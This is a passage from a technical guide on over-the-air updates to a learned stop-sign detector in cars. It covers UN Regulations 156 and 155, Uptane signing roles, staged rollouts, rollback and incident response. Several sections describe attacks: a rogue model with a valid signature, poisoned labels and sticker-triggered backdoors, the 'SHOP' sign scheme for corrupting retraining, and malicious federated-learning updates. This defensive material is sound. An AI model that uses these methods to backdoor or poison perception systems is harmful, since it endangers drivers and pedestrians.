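For each update, the OEM must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, the cars that will receive it and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. Before release, the OEM compares the update with each target car's last known hardware and software. This check matters for a detector that runs on two kinds of chip and with cameras in three positions. The OEM must keep the material that the authority inspected available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

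The car itself may install an update only if it has enough power to finish and to recover from a failure. If installation fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Before installation, the user must be able to find out what the update is for, what it changes and how long it takes. An update that needs a skilled action to complete it, such as recalibrating a sensor, can proceed only with a skilled person present or in control. If 3.3 required a newly calibrated camera, the OEM would in practice have to call the cars into workshops.

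The regulation specifies results and leaves most of the method to the OEM. The Vehicle Certification Agency names ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering*, as the closest standard. Published in 2023, it sets requirements for the organisation, the project, the servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign. A campaign is the delivery of an update to a chosen group of cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend the Interpretation Document for UN R156* summarises an April 2026 proposal for guidance on the regulation. The proposed guidance also refers to ISO 24089 but is not mandatory.

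Regulation 156 binds the OEM and does not mention the Tier-1's retraining. The OEM can write ISO 24089 into the interface agreement so that the Tier-1 delivers each model with the records the OEM needs. Neither the regulation nor the standard specifies how many faded signs a new model may miss.

### When new weights change the approved car

The regulation gives an OEM little basis for treating new weights as only a change of data, even when the code is unchanged. It defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction", and its definition of an update includes a change of configuration parameters. Version 3.3 and a new confidence setting are therefore both software updates.

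Deciding whether the update affects an approval is harder. The OEM must assess whether the update alters a parameter that defines an approved system, whether it adds or changes a function, and whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". The last condition is difficult to judge for a learned component, because the approved description of the function may be the same for versions 3.2 and 3.3 even though the tests were run with 3.2's weights.

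| Change | An update under Regulation 156? | Likely effect on approval |
|---|---|---|
| New weights; the car only displays signs | Yes | None, unless the display serves a regulated function |
| New weights; the detector influences braking | Yes | Depends on whether the old test results still hold |
| Higher minimum confidence for stop signs | Yes, as a configuration parameter | The same |
| The car now also brakes for "no entry" signs | Yes | An extension or a new approval, because the function is new |

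The right-hand column is a judgement, because the regulation sets no threshold for how far a model may change. An OEM could argue that 3.3 performs the same function within the same limits. An authority could answer that nearly every weight has changed and that nobody can infer the new behaviour from the old tests. The authority has the better argument when the detector influences the brakes. To address this, the OEM can repeat the relevant approval tests with 3.3 and show the authority the results before release. The planned rules for self-driving cars under Regulation 185 are stricter, because retraining produces a new version that needs another assessment.

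Changing shared weights can also affect a function that nobody meant to change. For example, new cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the speed limit. If it relies on the same detector to recognize speed-limit signs, retraining the detector on corrected stop-sign labels may change how well speed assistance works. The OEM therefore has to assess speed assistance too, even though the release note covers only stop signs.

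If the OEM reports a change to the approved type, the authority can either accept that the earlier approval still covers the changed version or require another test report. An extension adds the changed version to the existing approval.

An RX software identification number (RXSWIN) shows which approved software a car has. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so a car can have one RXSWIN for its steering software and another for driver assistance. Anyone with suitable equipment can read each RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic socket. The OEM keeps a register that links each RXSWIN to the software versions and their fingerprints.

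The RXSWIN has to change only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. If version 3.3 needs neither, cars with 3.2 and 3.3 can have the same RXSWIN. An investigator who wants to know which detector was running in a crash should therefore ask for the file's fingerprint as well.

These rules are still changing. A revised version of Regulation 156 became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). A working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the revised version as requiring an identification number for every approval that the OEM assesses during an update, except for systems the OEM does not plan to update. Japan has since asked whether authorities in other countries can see the OEM's register, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. A May 2026 proposal would add software-update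 provisions to 13 regulations, including Regulation 171 on driver assistance. As GlobalAutoRegs describes it, manufacturers could then apply for approvals that distinguish software in cars already on the road from software in new cars.

### Two repositories and four signing roles

The simplest way to protect 3.3 in transit is to sign it with one key that every car trusts. But anyone who steals that key can send anything to all 500,000 cars. Uptane, a public standard for vehicle updates, divides signing authority so that an attacker has to break into at least two parts of the system. A team that included Justin Cappos developed it, according to NYU's *Uptane releases new version of its Standard*. Regulation 156 requires that an update's authenticity and integrity be protected, but it does not require Uptane.

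Uptane uses two repositories, which are servers that hold files or signed information about them. The Image repository holds the update files. People control it and change it fairly rarely, so the OEM can keep its most valuable keys offline. The Director repository automatically looks up each car in a database and signs instructions on demand for which files the car should install. Its keys have to be available to a computer that is always online, which makes them easier to steal.

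The OEM can let the Tier-1 sign the detector by delegating this authority to the Tier-1's key. It limits the delegation to certain file names and, if it wishes, certain hardware, so someone who steals the key cannot use it to sign software for the steering. The OEM can also require both companies to sign the same description of the file.

Each repository divides signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | What this helps to stop |
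|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Continued use of a stolen key after the OEM has replaced it |
| Targets | Each file's name, size and fingerprint | Installation of a file that nobody authorised |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the Targets lists in a release | Combinations of genuine files that do not work together |
| Timestamp | The version and fingerprint of the latest Snapshot list | Old information presented as the latest |

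If the Targets role in the Image repository requires two signatures, the OEM can give one key to each of the two employees who approve a release. Cars will then reject any release that lacks either signature, so a manager can't skip an approval to save time.

### What the car checks before it installs the detector

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units. One of them, the Primary, communicates with the repositories on behalf of the others, the Secondaries. It begins by sending the Director a signed list of the software now in the car. It then carries out what Uptane calls full verification:

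1. It obtains the current time from a secure source.
2. It checks the Director's Root, Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets lists, in that order, for valid signatures, version numbers and expiry dates.
3. If the Director wants it to install something new, it makes the same checks on the Image repository's lists.
4. It compares the two repositories' descriptions of the file and stops if they differ.
5. It downloads the file and compares its size and fingerprint with the signed values.

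The receiving unit also checks that the file suits its hardware. A release counter, which Uptane recommends, prevents it from accepting an older release.

Some Secondaries have too little memory or computing power for full verification. They may instead do what Uptane calls partial verification, which requires them to check at least the time and the Director's Targets list. A camera computer that can run a neural network has enough memory and computing power for full verification, so the OEM should require it there.

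An attacker might record the genuine update to version 3.1, which had a known weakness, and send it to a car that now has 3.2. The signature is valid, but the car rejects the update because the version numbers in the lists are lower than before. If the attacker instead keeps resending last month's lists to hide version 3.3 from the car, the lists eventually expire and the car can report a problem. Expiry protects the car only if the attacker cannot turn back its clock.

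A thief with only the Director's keys cannot make cars install a file unless the Image repository has also signed it, but could still withhold 3.3 from some cars. A thief with only the Image repository's signing keys can sign a rogue detector, but the Director will not tell any car to install it. But a Secondary that performs only partial verification relies on the Director's list, so someone who has the Director's keys and also controls the car's Primary could give it a rogue file.

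Signatures do not stop an attacker from blocking the radio link, which keeps the car on its old version. The OEM has to notice that the car has stopped reporting.

### A rogue model with a valid signature

Dede and colleagues describe a rogue-update scenario in which an outsider or an employee gets into the OEM's servers, uploads an altered image-recognition model and starts an ordinary update. The cars accept it because the request comes from a trusted server. The new model might fail to recognise pedestrians or contain a backdoor. Restoring the old version can be difficult if the attacker has also changed the certificates or policies that control updates.

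Uptane stops the simplest form of this attack, in which the intruder controls only the Director. It does not stop an authorised group of employees from signing a bad model or detect tampering at the Tier-1 before signing. The standard treats malware in a trusted package and attacks on the build system as out of scope, and suggests combining Uptane with other tools for those. If the purchased truck-perception weights contain a backdoor, 3.3 can pass every check in the car, because a valid signature proves where the file came from, not how the detector responds to a yellow sticker.

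The two employees who sign the model can at least check that it matches the records. Before signing, each should calculate the file's fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints in the training record, the regression test and the acceptance report. If someone replaced the model after the tests, the fingerprints will differ. The second signature adds little protection if both employees just click "approve" when they receive an email request.

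This check does not reveal poisoned data, because the tested model and the signed model are then the same.

### Silent trials and the first 1%

Even a careful regression test covers only roads that somebody has filmed, so the OEM can run version 3.3 silently in customers' cars before letting it influence anything. Version 3.2 keeps control while 3.3 processes the same camera images, and the car records each case where only one version confirms a stop sign.

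If each car drives 10,000 miles a year and meets 20 stop signs per 1,000 miles, 5,000 cars will pass about 2,700 stop signs a day. That is close to the 3,000 approaches in the acceptance test, though commuters will pass the same signs repeatedly. The comparison can't be used to find signs that both versions miss, or to learn how drivers behind react when 3.3 makes the car brake. The chip needs enough spare capacity to run two models without delaying the one in control. The OEM also has to record the silent model as a software update.

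After the silent trial comes a staged release, in which the OEM activates 3.3 in a small share of the fleet and waits before adding more cars. One per cent of 500,000 cars is 5,000. Suppose 3.3 has a fault that shows itself once per 2,000 car-days, a car-day being one car in use for one day. The OEM can expect 5,000 ÷ 2,000 = 2.5 events a day. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one on the first day is

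1 − e^(−2.5) ≈ 92%

This assumes that the OEM learns of every event, but when a car fails to react to a stop sign, the driver usually brakes and forgets about it. If only one event in ten reaches the OEM, it can expect 0.25 reports on the first day, and the chance of getting at least one falls to 22%.

A backdoor causes no incidents until someone triggers it, so the absence of incidents is no evidence against a backdoor. An attacker who has put one into 3.3 has good reason to wait until all 500,000 cars have the update before using the stickers. A small first stage still limits the damage if someone discovers the tampering before then.

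For ordinary faults, a quiet period does place a limit on the failure rate. After n car-days without an event, the OEM can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, by the same rule as in the acceptance test. With a week at each stage and complete reporting, the limits are:

| Stage | Cars with 3.3 | Total car-days so far | Fault rate still possible | Events a day if all cars had 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
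| 1% | 5,000 | 35,000 | 1 in 11,700 car-days | 43 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 385,000 | 1 in 128,000 | 4 |
| 50% | 250,000 | 2,135,000 | 1 in 712,000 | 0.7 |

Waiting prolongs the danger when the old version is the unsafe one. If the labelling error makes 3.2 miss one sign in every 10,000 car-days, the 495,000 cars without the update miss about 50 signs a day, or nearly 350 during the first week. After that week, the highest plausible fault rate for 3.3 would cause 43 events a day across the whole fleet, slightly fewer than the known flaw causes now. If the events are equally serious and the OEM hears of all of them, it has a good case for skipping the 10% stage. It has no reason to rush an update that only improves the dashboard display.

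The choice of cars matters as much as their number. The first 5,000 should include every chip and camera position and as many regions as the law allows. Cars in China have to wait until the OEM has filed the update there. If owners can postpone installation, the first group will consist of people who accept updates quickly, and they may drive newer cars or live in cities. A July release cannot test 3.3 in snow, so the OEM should keep monitoring the fleet into the winter.

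### Returning to the old version

An update can seem to install successfully and still cause a fault some time later. In October 2025, for example, Stellantis sent an over-the-air update to some Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Ars Technica reported that some of the vehicles then lost power, and that several owners said they were driving at the time. The company withdrew the update and sent out a correction. The update concerned the car's communication and entertainment software, so the incident is not evidence about learned components.

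Regulation 156 covers failed or interrupted installations, but it does not require a car to return to its previous version if a successfully installed model drives badly. The OEM has to plan for that itself, usually by giving the camera's computer two storage areas. Version 3.3 goes into the empty one while 3.2 remains in the other, and the car switches to 3.3 at its next start. If 3.3 does not start properly, the car automatically returns to 3.2.

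Rolling back a week later conflicts with replay protection. The car now rejects any version older than 3.3, and it cannot distinguish the OEM's rollback to 3.2 from an attacker's replay. The OEM can solve this by releasing the 3.2 weights as version 3.4, with a higher release counter and fresh signatures. Version 3.4 should also include the old confidence settings, because nobody has tested the weights from one version with the settings from another.

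The OEM has to assess and record version 3.4 like any other update. If 3.3 led to an extended approval, the software identification numbers have to match again after the update to 3.4. An OEM that prepares and tests 3.4 before releasing 3.3 can react within hours.

Returning to the old model brings back its flaw, in this case trouble with half-hidden signs. If neither version is acceptable, the OEM can send a small update that stops the detector from influencing the brakes and tells the driver. Some cars will not receive it promptly. Halder, Ghosal and Conti (2019), in *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles*, point out that people leave cars for days in underground car parks with no reception. The OEM should therefore count the cars that have confirmed the rollback, not the messages it has sent, because some messages may not have arrived.

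### Signatures that have to last 15 years

All these checks are secure only if nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. That depends on certain mathematical problems remaining too hard to solve in a reasonable time. A car sold in 2027 may still accept updates in 2042, so its signature algorithm may have to remain secure for 15 years.

Advances in mathematics or computing can break an algorithm within that time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, for example, could forge most kinds of signature in use today. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist such computers.

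Researchers publicly examined the new algorithms for years before NIST standardised them, which is a good reason to choose one for new cars. That scrutiny doesn't justify building one permanently into a chip, though, because researchers will keep attacking the algorithms.

Uptane allows an OEM to replace signing keys and algorithms. Every public key comes with the name of its algorithm, and a new Root list can add keys and remove old ones. A car accepts Root list 8 only if it is signed with enough keys from list 7 and enough from list 8. The OEM can therefore change algorithms in two steps. It first sends an update, signed with the old algorithm, that contains the software for checking the new signatures. Then it sends a Root list with the new keys.

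Both steps have to happen while the old signatures are still secure, because attackers who can forge those signatures can also forge the Root list that is supposed to replace the old keys. A car that was offline throughout the change still trusts the old keys when it reconnects, because it works through the Root lists one by one. If the old algorithm has been broken by then, it is safest to have a workshop install the new keys by cable.

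Small control units need separate attention because those that check only the Director's Targets list may never process a Root list. In an older edition of Uptane's deployment guide, such units receive new Root information inside a new software image.

If the read-only program that begins secure boot supports only one signature algorithm, no update can add another. The OEM has to order chips that support a second algorithm or allow an authorised replacement of the signature-checking program. Post-quantum signatures and keys also take up more space. A signature with ECDSA, a common current algorithm, can take 64 bytes. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, needs 2,420 bytes for a signature and 1,312 for a public key. A Root list with eight such keys and four signatures comes to about 20 kilobytes. Uptane calls for limits on the size of the lists a car will download,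 as a defence against floods of data. A 16-kilobyte limit, though ample in 2027, would make the car reject the list containing its replacement keys.

An OEM that does not want to rely on a single generation of algorithms can require one signature of each kind, so that an attacker has to break both algorithms. The Root list must require signatures from both keys, because two keys with the same broken algorithm could satisfy a rule of "any two out of four".

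The OEM can test all this before the first sale. It changes a production car's keys to a different algorithm and installs version 3.3 with the new signature. It leaves a second car switched off during the change and then tries to update it. If either car needs a new chip, the OEM still has time to order one.

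## Watching the fleet, reusing its data and responding to incidents

Version 3.3 of the stop-sign detector passed its tests on roads as they were before its release. Since then, road authorities have put up new signs, cameras have aged, and people may have put stickers on stop signs. The OEM learns of these changes only if cars, drivers or suppliers report them and somebody compares the reports.

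### What the cars report and who sees it

| What the OEM watches | Example | Who usually sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between sources | The map shows a stop sign that the detector did not confirm | OEM's driver-assistance engineers |
| Driver interventions | The driver brakes hard at a junction where the car was not slowing down | OEM's driver-assistance engineers |
| Changes in input | Pictures become blurrier, or a new sign design appears | Tier-1, if the OEM forwards the data |
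| Sensor health | The camera has shifted in its mount | OEM's service department |
| Security alerts | A failed signature check, or unknown messages on the car's network | OEM's security staff |
| Reports from people | Complaints, accident reports, a researcher's email | OEM's customer service or legal department |

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) has a similar list for AI systems in general. It also calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies a possible new risk.

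Most of these signals are ambiguous. A driver who brakes before a junction may have noticed that the car was not slowing down, or may just like to brake early. If the detector misses a sign that is also missing from the map, and the driver stops as usual, none of these signals will reveal the error. Sensor checks are easier to interpret. In an example from *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, the car checks its camera's calibration every ten minutes, and recalibrates or switches to other sensors if the error exceeds two pixels. If thousands of cars fail that check after a hot summer, the camera mount is probably at fault.

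The cars report to the OEM's servers, so the Tier-1, which is the company that can retrain the detector, receives only the data the OEM forwards. The labelling firm normally receives none. The interface agreement should therefore specify which recordings the OEM forwards and how quickly.

Information can also fail to reach the right team within the OEM. *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring* (Grimm, 2026) describes security centres in which junior analysts sort the alerts, more experienced ones investigate and plan a response, and the most senior handle critical cases and look for unknown threats. If a yellow sticker made a car miss a stop sign, these analysts would probably never find out, because it would cause no security alert. The driver-assistance engineers might see that the car missed the sign but blame dirt.

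ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification for automated driving, treats field monitoring and cybersecurity monitoring as separate parts. Chen and colleagues combine the two in their safety framework and use the results to update both the requirements and the test cases. An OEM can start smaller by having its field-monitoring and cybersecurity teams review the same weekly list of unexplained missed road signs.

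Driverless taxis involve another company, the operator. *Safety Monitoring Framework*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, proposes dividing the monitoring between manufacturer and operator. The operator would set out its share in a safety case for the particular service.

### What ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 ask for

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system in operation, with sections on planning, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, safety measures, field data collection, evaluation of the risks found, and retraining. Developers must have a way to respond to unacceptable risks, and a modified system needs new approval before it returns to the road.

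Re-evaluating the argument can change a requirement even if the detector's performance has not changed. The limit of 0.1% missed signs assumed 20 stop signs per 1,000 miles. If the fleet encounters 35, the limit falls to about 0.06%. The 3,000 test approaches without a failure are then too few to support the claim, and the OEM needs about 5,250 without a failure.

Grimm sets out the steps in ISO/SAE 21434 for handling security information. The company evaluates an event to see whether it reveals a weakness, analyses whether an attacker could exploit the weakness, and rates the risk. It then either accepts the risk or chooses countermeasures. For each incident, it writes a response plan that names the actions, the people responsible, whom to inform, how to measure progress and when to close the case. Grimm finds gaps in the standard, especially in incident handling. It would help to state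 in the interface agreement that a report of altered labels counts as security information, because a team used to software flaws might not otherwise enter it into this process.

UN Regulation 155 requires the OEM to monitor its vehicles continually, including after their first registration, using data and logs from the vehicles while respecting owners' privacy rights. The OEM must deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. The OEM must also be able to supply data for investigating an attack afterwards.

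Many companies still get more security information from outside sources than from their own cars. Grimm cites a 2024 survey in which vulnerability databases and suppliers had become the main sources, while the use of vehicle data was growing slowly.

### Telling a changed road from an attack

A sudden rise in missed stop signs might come from a new sign design, early snow, a bad update or somebody with a roll of stickers. Several clues help to separate them:

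| Clue | Points to a changed environment | Points to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Whole regions, or roads where an authority has replaced signs | A few unrelated junctions, or cars everywhere at once |
| Timing | Gradual, or in step with weather and roadworks | Abrupt, with no such explanation |
| Versions | Older and newer models both have trouble | Only models with a common dataset, file or update fail |
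| Confidence | Falls as the picture gets worse | Stays high while the class is wrong |
| Other evidence | Drivers and other carmakers report the same conditions | Security alerts, or the same odd mark on several signs |

None of these clues is conclusive. Grimm notes that an attack on a shared vulnerability could cause similar physical effects in many cars at about the same time, but a faulty update could do that too.

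Replaying the recording gives firmer evidence. The OEM runs the saved pictures through an untouched copy of the same model on a test computer. If the copy finds the stop sign, something in the car altered the pictures, the model or the messages, and the security staff should examine that car. If the copy also misses the sign, an engineer digitally removes the sticker and tries again. If the model recognises the sign only without the sticker, it has either a natural weakness or a backdoor. The Tier-1 can look for the same sticker in its training data to decide which. For these tests, the car must save a few seconds of video along with the model's output and fingerprint, not just the message "sign missed".

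The OEM also has to allow for chance. Suppose it watches 10,000 junctions, 100 of its cars pass each one every week, and the detector misses 0.1% of signs. The average is then 0.1 misses per junction per week. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least two at a given junction is

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.47%

An alarm set at two misses would therefore go off without cause at about 47 junctions every week, while one set at four would do so about once in six months. Some signs are hard to see and will set off the alarm repeatedly, but the OEM wants to know about those anyway.

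The OEM can respond before anyone has established the motive. A sticker on a sign endangers the same drivers whether a child or an attacker put it there, and the OEM should have the sign cleaned either way.

### How recordings become training data

Most driving is too ordinary to be worth uploading, so the OEM defines triggers, such as a mismatch with the map. The car uploads a short clip when one occurs. Software or staff remove clips that the OEM isn't allowed to keep, blur faces and number plates, and discard near-duplicates. Annotators label the remaining clips, and the Tier-1 adds them to a new version of the dataset. Some should go into the test set rather than the training set, provided the training set has no clip of the same sign.

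At the mileage assumed for the silent trial, the 500,000 cars pass about 274,000 stop signs a day. A trigger that fires at one in 1,000 of them produces 274 clips a day. Within about six months, there are more clips than the 52,000 images in the original dataset.

These clips are a biased sample because they mainly show situations where the car or driver noticed a problem. If the Tier-1 trained only on them, the detector might get worse at ordinary signs. Strangers can also influence what the clips contain by placing things in front of the cars.

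LHP's *What is ISO/PAS 8800 Standard?* lists field-monitoring data as one of the specification's five kinds of dataset and recommends version control for all of them. The programs that sort this data also need attention, because ISO gives field monitoring outside the vehicle as an example of something that can indirectly affect safety. For example, if an AI filter at the OEM discards clips of faded signs as "unusable", the next sign detector will not learn from them.

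### The "SHOP" sign

Dede and colleagues describe how an attacker could influence a future model without breaking into any computer. The attacker makes a sign that looks like a stop sign but has the word "SHOP" on it. People would not take it for a real traffic sign, but a self-driving car might stop to be safe and report an anomaly. A human reviewer sees a joke or an advertisement and teaches the model not to stop for "SHOP". The attacker repeats this with several cars to make the correction more likely to get into the next model. Once the fleet has the update, a sticker that changes the T on a real stop sign to an H could make the cars drive on.

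The reviewer's answer was correct for the sign in the picture, so a second annotator might not help. Both would agree that a "SHOP" sign is not a stop sign. The scenario is hypothetical, and Dede and colleagues did not test how many reports it would take. A few dozen images would be a tiny share of the dataset, but they might be nearly all of its examples of stop-shaped signs with the wrong word.

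Their proposed countermeasures include hardening the model, redundant hardware and a way for real signs to authenticate themselves to the car. A second camera is little help if it feeds the same retrained model, and authentication would require road authorities to equip their signs. The OEM and the Tier-1 can interrupt the attack earlier:

| Point in the chain | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
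| Reports arrive | Limit how many clips from one place or one group of cars can enter a dataset, and compare the place with the map | OEM |
| A reviewer labels the clip | Ask what is in the picture and, separately, what the car should do; send every "do not stop" for a stop-like sign to a safety engineer | OEM and Tier-1 |
| Images enter the dataset | List new examples that differ only slightly from a real sign but have the opposite label | Tier-1 |
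| The new model is ready | Change the T to an H on recorded stop signs and see whether the model still finds them | OEM |
| The car approaches a real junction | Compare the detector with the map | Car |

The safety engineer may decide that the car should keep treating "SHOP" signs as stop signs. The car will then occasionally stop needlessly in front of a shop, with some risk of a rear-end collision. The OEM can reduce that risk by marking the fake sign's location on the map instead of changing the model for every junction in the country.

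Changing the letters in recordings is probably the most useful of these checks, because it works even if nobody suspected the reports. Engineers can run the same kind of check on every exception the model has learned from the fleet's data, by working out what small change would make a real stop sign look like that exception.

### Federated learning and the zero-trust study

Federated learning avoids collecting the recordings in one place. Each car or supplier trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. A server averages them:

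new weight = old weight + average of the participants' changes

Sending model changes instead of videos reduces the data transmitted and keeps footage of people's streets off the server, though the changes can still reveal something about the data. It also lets a dishonest participant alter the model directly. If the server averages changes from 100 participants, one of them can raise a weight by 0.02 by sending a change of 2.0. If the server cuts every change to at most 0.05, one attacker can move the weight by only 0.0005, but 20 attackers together can still move it by 0.01.

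*Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (Puppala, August 2026) tested a "zero trust" defence, in which the server checks a participant each time instead of trusting it after one login. The server examines the size and direction of each change, its effect on a separate set of data, the state of the device that sent it and the device's earlier contributions. It then accepts the change, gives it less weight or rejects it.

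The data consisted of 144,000 synthetic five-minute records from 240 imaginary devices by 12 vendors. The devices were add-ons that owners fit to their cars, and the models predicted maintenance problems and detected misuse of updates. When 20% of the selected participants were malicious, the protected model caught 84% of the intrusions, compared with about 90% without an attack. With a method that ignores extreme values, the model caught 72%. Puppala gives two different figures for plain averaging, 61% and 69%. The defence did better than either, but the server still accepted nearly 19% of the malicious changes.

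The results provide little evidence about cameras. The simulated attackers also tried to make the model miss intrusions in general, which a test on separate data can reveal. A backdoor that leaves ordinary results unchanged would be harder to catch. In the simulation, a heatwave changed an honest vendor's temperature and voltage data, and the checks could delay its contributions because they looked unusual. Contributions from the first cars to film a new sign design might be delayed for the same reason.

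For the stop-sign detector, federated learning would also make the "SHOP" problem worse. If no recording leaves the car, no annotator sees the sign, and the car must get the label from something else, such as whether the driver stopped. An attacker could then teach the model by driving past the fake sign. After an incident, the Tier-1 would have no images to search. It would need to know which participant sent which change, but secure aggregation, a common privacy technique, hides this from the server. An OEM that wants federated learning for a detector connected to the brakes should first ask how the Tier-1 would undo one participant's contributions.

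### The Volkswagen data exposure

Collecting recordings centrally also creates risks. In December 2024 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* and the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, reported that data from about 800,000 electric cars made by the Volkswagen group's brands had been accessible in Amazon cloud storage for months. For about 460,000 of them, the data included locations, some precise enough to show where a car was parked. Cariad, the group's software company, had misconfigured its systems. It closed the gap after the club alerted it.

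Several organisations had a part in this: owners had bought their cars from Volkswagen, Audi, Seat or Škoda, Cariad processed the data, and Amazon supplied the storage. Amazon leaves its customer, in this case Cariad, to decide who has access to the data, so secure data centres could not have prevented the mistake. From the owners' point of view, the brand that sold them the car had lost their data.

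Mistakes of this kind matter in vehicle security. In *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026), 321 of the vulnerabilities collected (49.5%) were outside the vehicle, and 245 of those were in cloud platforms. The paper cites studies in which each connected car used an average of 5.1 such platforms. Regulation 155's threat list includes data breaches caused by administrators' errors, so an OEM has to consider such breaches in its risk assessment.

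Under EU data protection law, the company that decides why and how to use personal data must normally report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it. A company that processes the data on another's behalf must alert that company without undue delay. The interface agreement should therefore name one company to check the storage settings and one to report a breach.

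The OEM can also store less data. To investigate a missed stop sign, engineers need the junction, the time and the model version, but rarely the owner's identity or the rest of the journey. The OEM should separate permission to read the stored data from permission to change it, because an outsider who reads the clips violates people's privacy, and one who replaces them can poison the next model.

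### Tampered labels reported two years after sale

Suppose the labelling firm reviews old access logs two years after the first cars went on sale. It finds that a former supervisor's account changed 50 labels in batch 31 from "stop" to "speed limit". All 50 images show a small yellow sticker on the sign. By now the cars run version 3.5 of the detector.

| Step | Responsible company | Result | Example timetable |
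|---|---|---|---|
| Report the changes and preserve the logs | Labelling firm | List of images, accounts and times | Day 1 |
| Alert the OEM and trace the models | Tier-1 | Affected datasets, models and customers | Day 2 |
| Preserve cloud access logs | Cloud provider, at the Tier-1's request | Copy that nobody can alter | Day 2 |
| Test the released model with the sticker | OEM, with images from the Tier-1 | Missed signs with and without it | Day 3 |
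| Trace the cars | OEM | Number of cars by version and country | Day 3 |
| Restrict the function | OEM | Signed settings for the affected cars | Day 4 |
| Notify authorities and owners | OEM | Dated notices | From day 4 |
| Correct the data and retrain | Tier-1 | New model with its training record | Weeks 2 to 5 |
| Test the new model | OEM | Test report | Weeks 6 to 8 |
| Approve and release | OEM | Count of cars with the new model | From week 9 |

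**Tracing.** The training records show that every version since 3.2 used batch 31, so going back to an older version would not help. The Tier-1 also has to look for other models the detector has affected, because it may have started another model from the detector's weights or used the detector to suggest labels for later batches. If it sold the detector to other OEMs, it has to warn them. The OEM finds 470,000 cars with version 3.5 and 22,000 with older versions. Another 8,000 have not reported for months.

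The 50 images make up a smaller share of the dataset than in any of the poisoning studies on driving models, so they may not have created a backdoor. The OEM can test this quickly because it now knows the trigger. It pastes the sticker onto 200 recorded stop signs, and version 3.5 misses 140 of them, but only one without the sticker. If the sticker had made no difference, the companies could have corrected the labels in the next ordinary update.

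**Restricting the function.** Switching everything off would remove the detector's help when drivers overlook stop signs. If they overlook one in 10,000, that is about 27 a day across the fleet, and the detector currently helps with most of those. The backdoor makes the detector miss stop signs with a sticker, but its "stop" outputs remain as reliable as before. In supervised cars, the OEM can therefore leave the braking on, tell drivers not to rely on it, and have the car slow down at every stop sign on the map, even if the detector reports a speed limit. In a Level 3 car, nobody may be watching the road, so the OEM should disable automated driving on roads with stop signs until the repair is ready.

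The OEM can impose such a restriction quickly only if it has prepared it in advance. Grimm points out that developing an update may take months, and proposes building responses into the car and having them approved beforehand, so that the OEM only needs to activate them by radio. One of Grimm's examples is disconnecting the car from the internet, which would be a mistake here because the cars need the connection to receive the new model. The command that activates a restriction needs the same signatures as an update, since anyone who could forge it could switch off a safety function in half a million cars.

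**Notifying.** Regulation 155 requires the OEM to report more often than once a year "if relevant", but sets no deadline in hours for a single incident. Other laws are stricter. EU vehicle-approval law requires the manufacturer to inform the authorities immediately if its vehicles present a serious risk. In the United States, an OEM has five working days to notify NHTSA after determining that a safety defect exists. The OEM should give authorities the full details, including a picture of the sticker. The public notice can say that the car may misread certain altered signs, without explaining how to make one. The OEM should also inform the police, because whoever placed the stickers may place more.

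**Retraining and testing.** The Tier-1 first makes a sealed copy of the old dataset as evidence. It then has another firm relabel everything the supervisor's account touched, including the images that look normal. It keeps some of the sticker images, correctly labelled, so that the model learns to ignore the sticker. It gives the OEM other sticker images, from different places, for the test. The new version must again meet Hawkins's requirements for missed signs, false detections and position, and pass the full regression test. The sticker counts as one more difficult condition, with its own 300 approaches. Some of these should use real stickers on a closed road, since stickers pasted into images look the same in every light.

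While writing the response plan, the companies should decide when an incident can be closed, for example when 98% of the cars have confirmed that they have the new model and the OEM has written to the owners of the rest. Dede and colleagues recommend rehearsing incidents in simulated exercises. A useful exercise would be to give the Tier-1 a random batch number on a Friday afternoon and time how long it takes to name the affected cars.

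### Patching code and repairing a model

| | Flaw in Bluetooth code | Backdoor from false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A few faulty lines | Images scattered through the dataset |
| Repair | Change those lines | Correct the data and train again |
| Review | Compare old and new code | Compare test results, because nearly all weights differ |
| Evidence of success | The known attack fails, and reviewers can see why | The known trigger fails, but others may exist |
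| Side effects | Usually in nearby functions | Possibly in any class of sign |

The evidence suggests that training version 3.5 a little longer on clean images would not reliably remove a backdoor. Such training only weakened the backdoors in Liao and colleagues' lane detector and in the BadNets experiment, and it activated the one that Jin and colleagues designed.

Retraining from weights that were not trained on batch 31 removes the cause, provided the Tier-1 has found all the bad images. In the BadNets experiment, the trigger did far less harm to the model retrained from clean weights. If the purchased truck-perception weights are suspect, the Tier-1 has to replace those too.

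Training from scratch takes more computing time, and the results are less predictable. LHP describes research by General Motors and Texas A&M University in which two identical models, trained on slightly different small batches of the same dataset, gave drastically different results. The Tier-1 should therefore train several candidates and let the OEM test the best one, as it did for the first version. It should also schedule time for a second attempt.

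### Recalls by update

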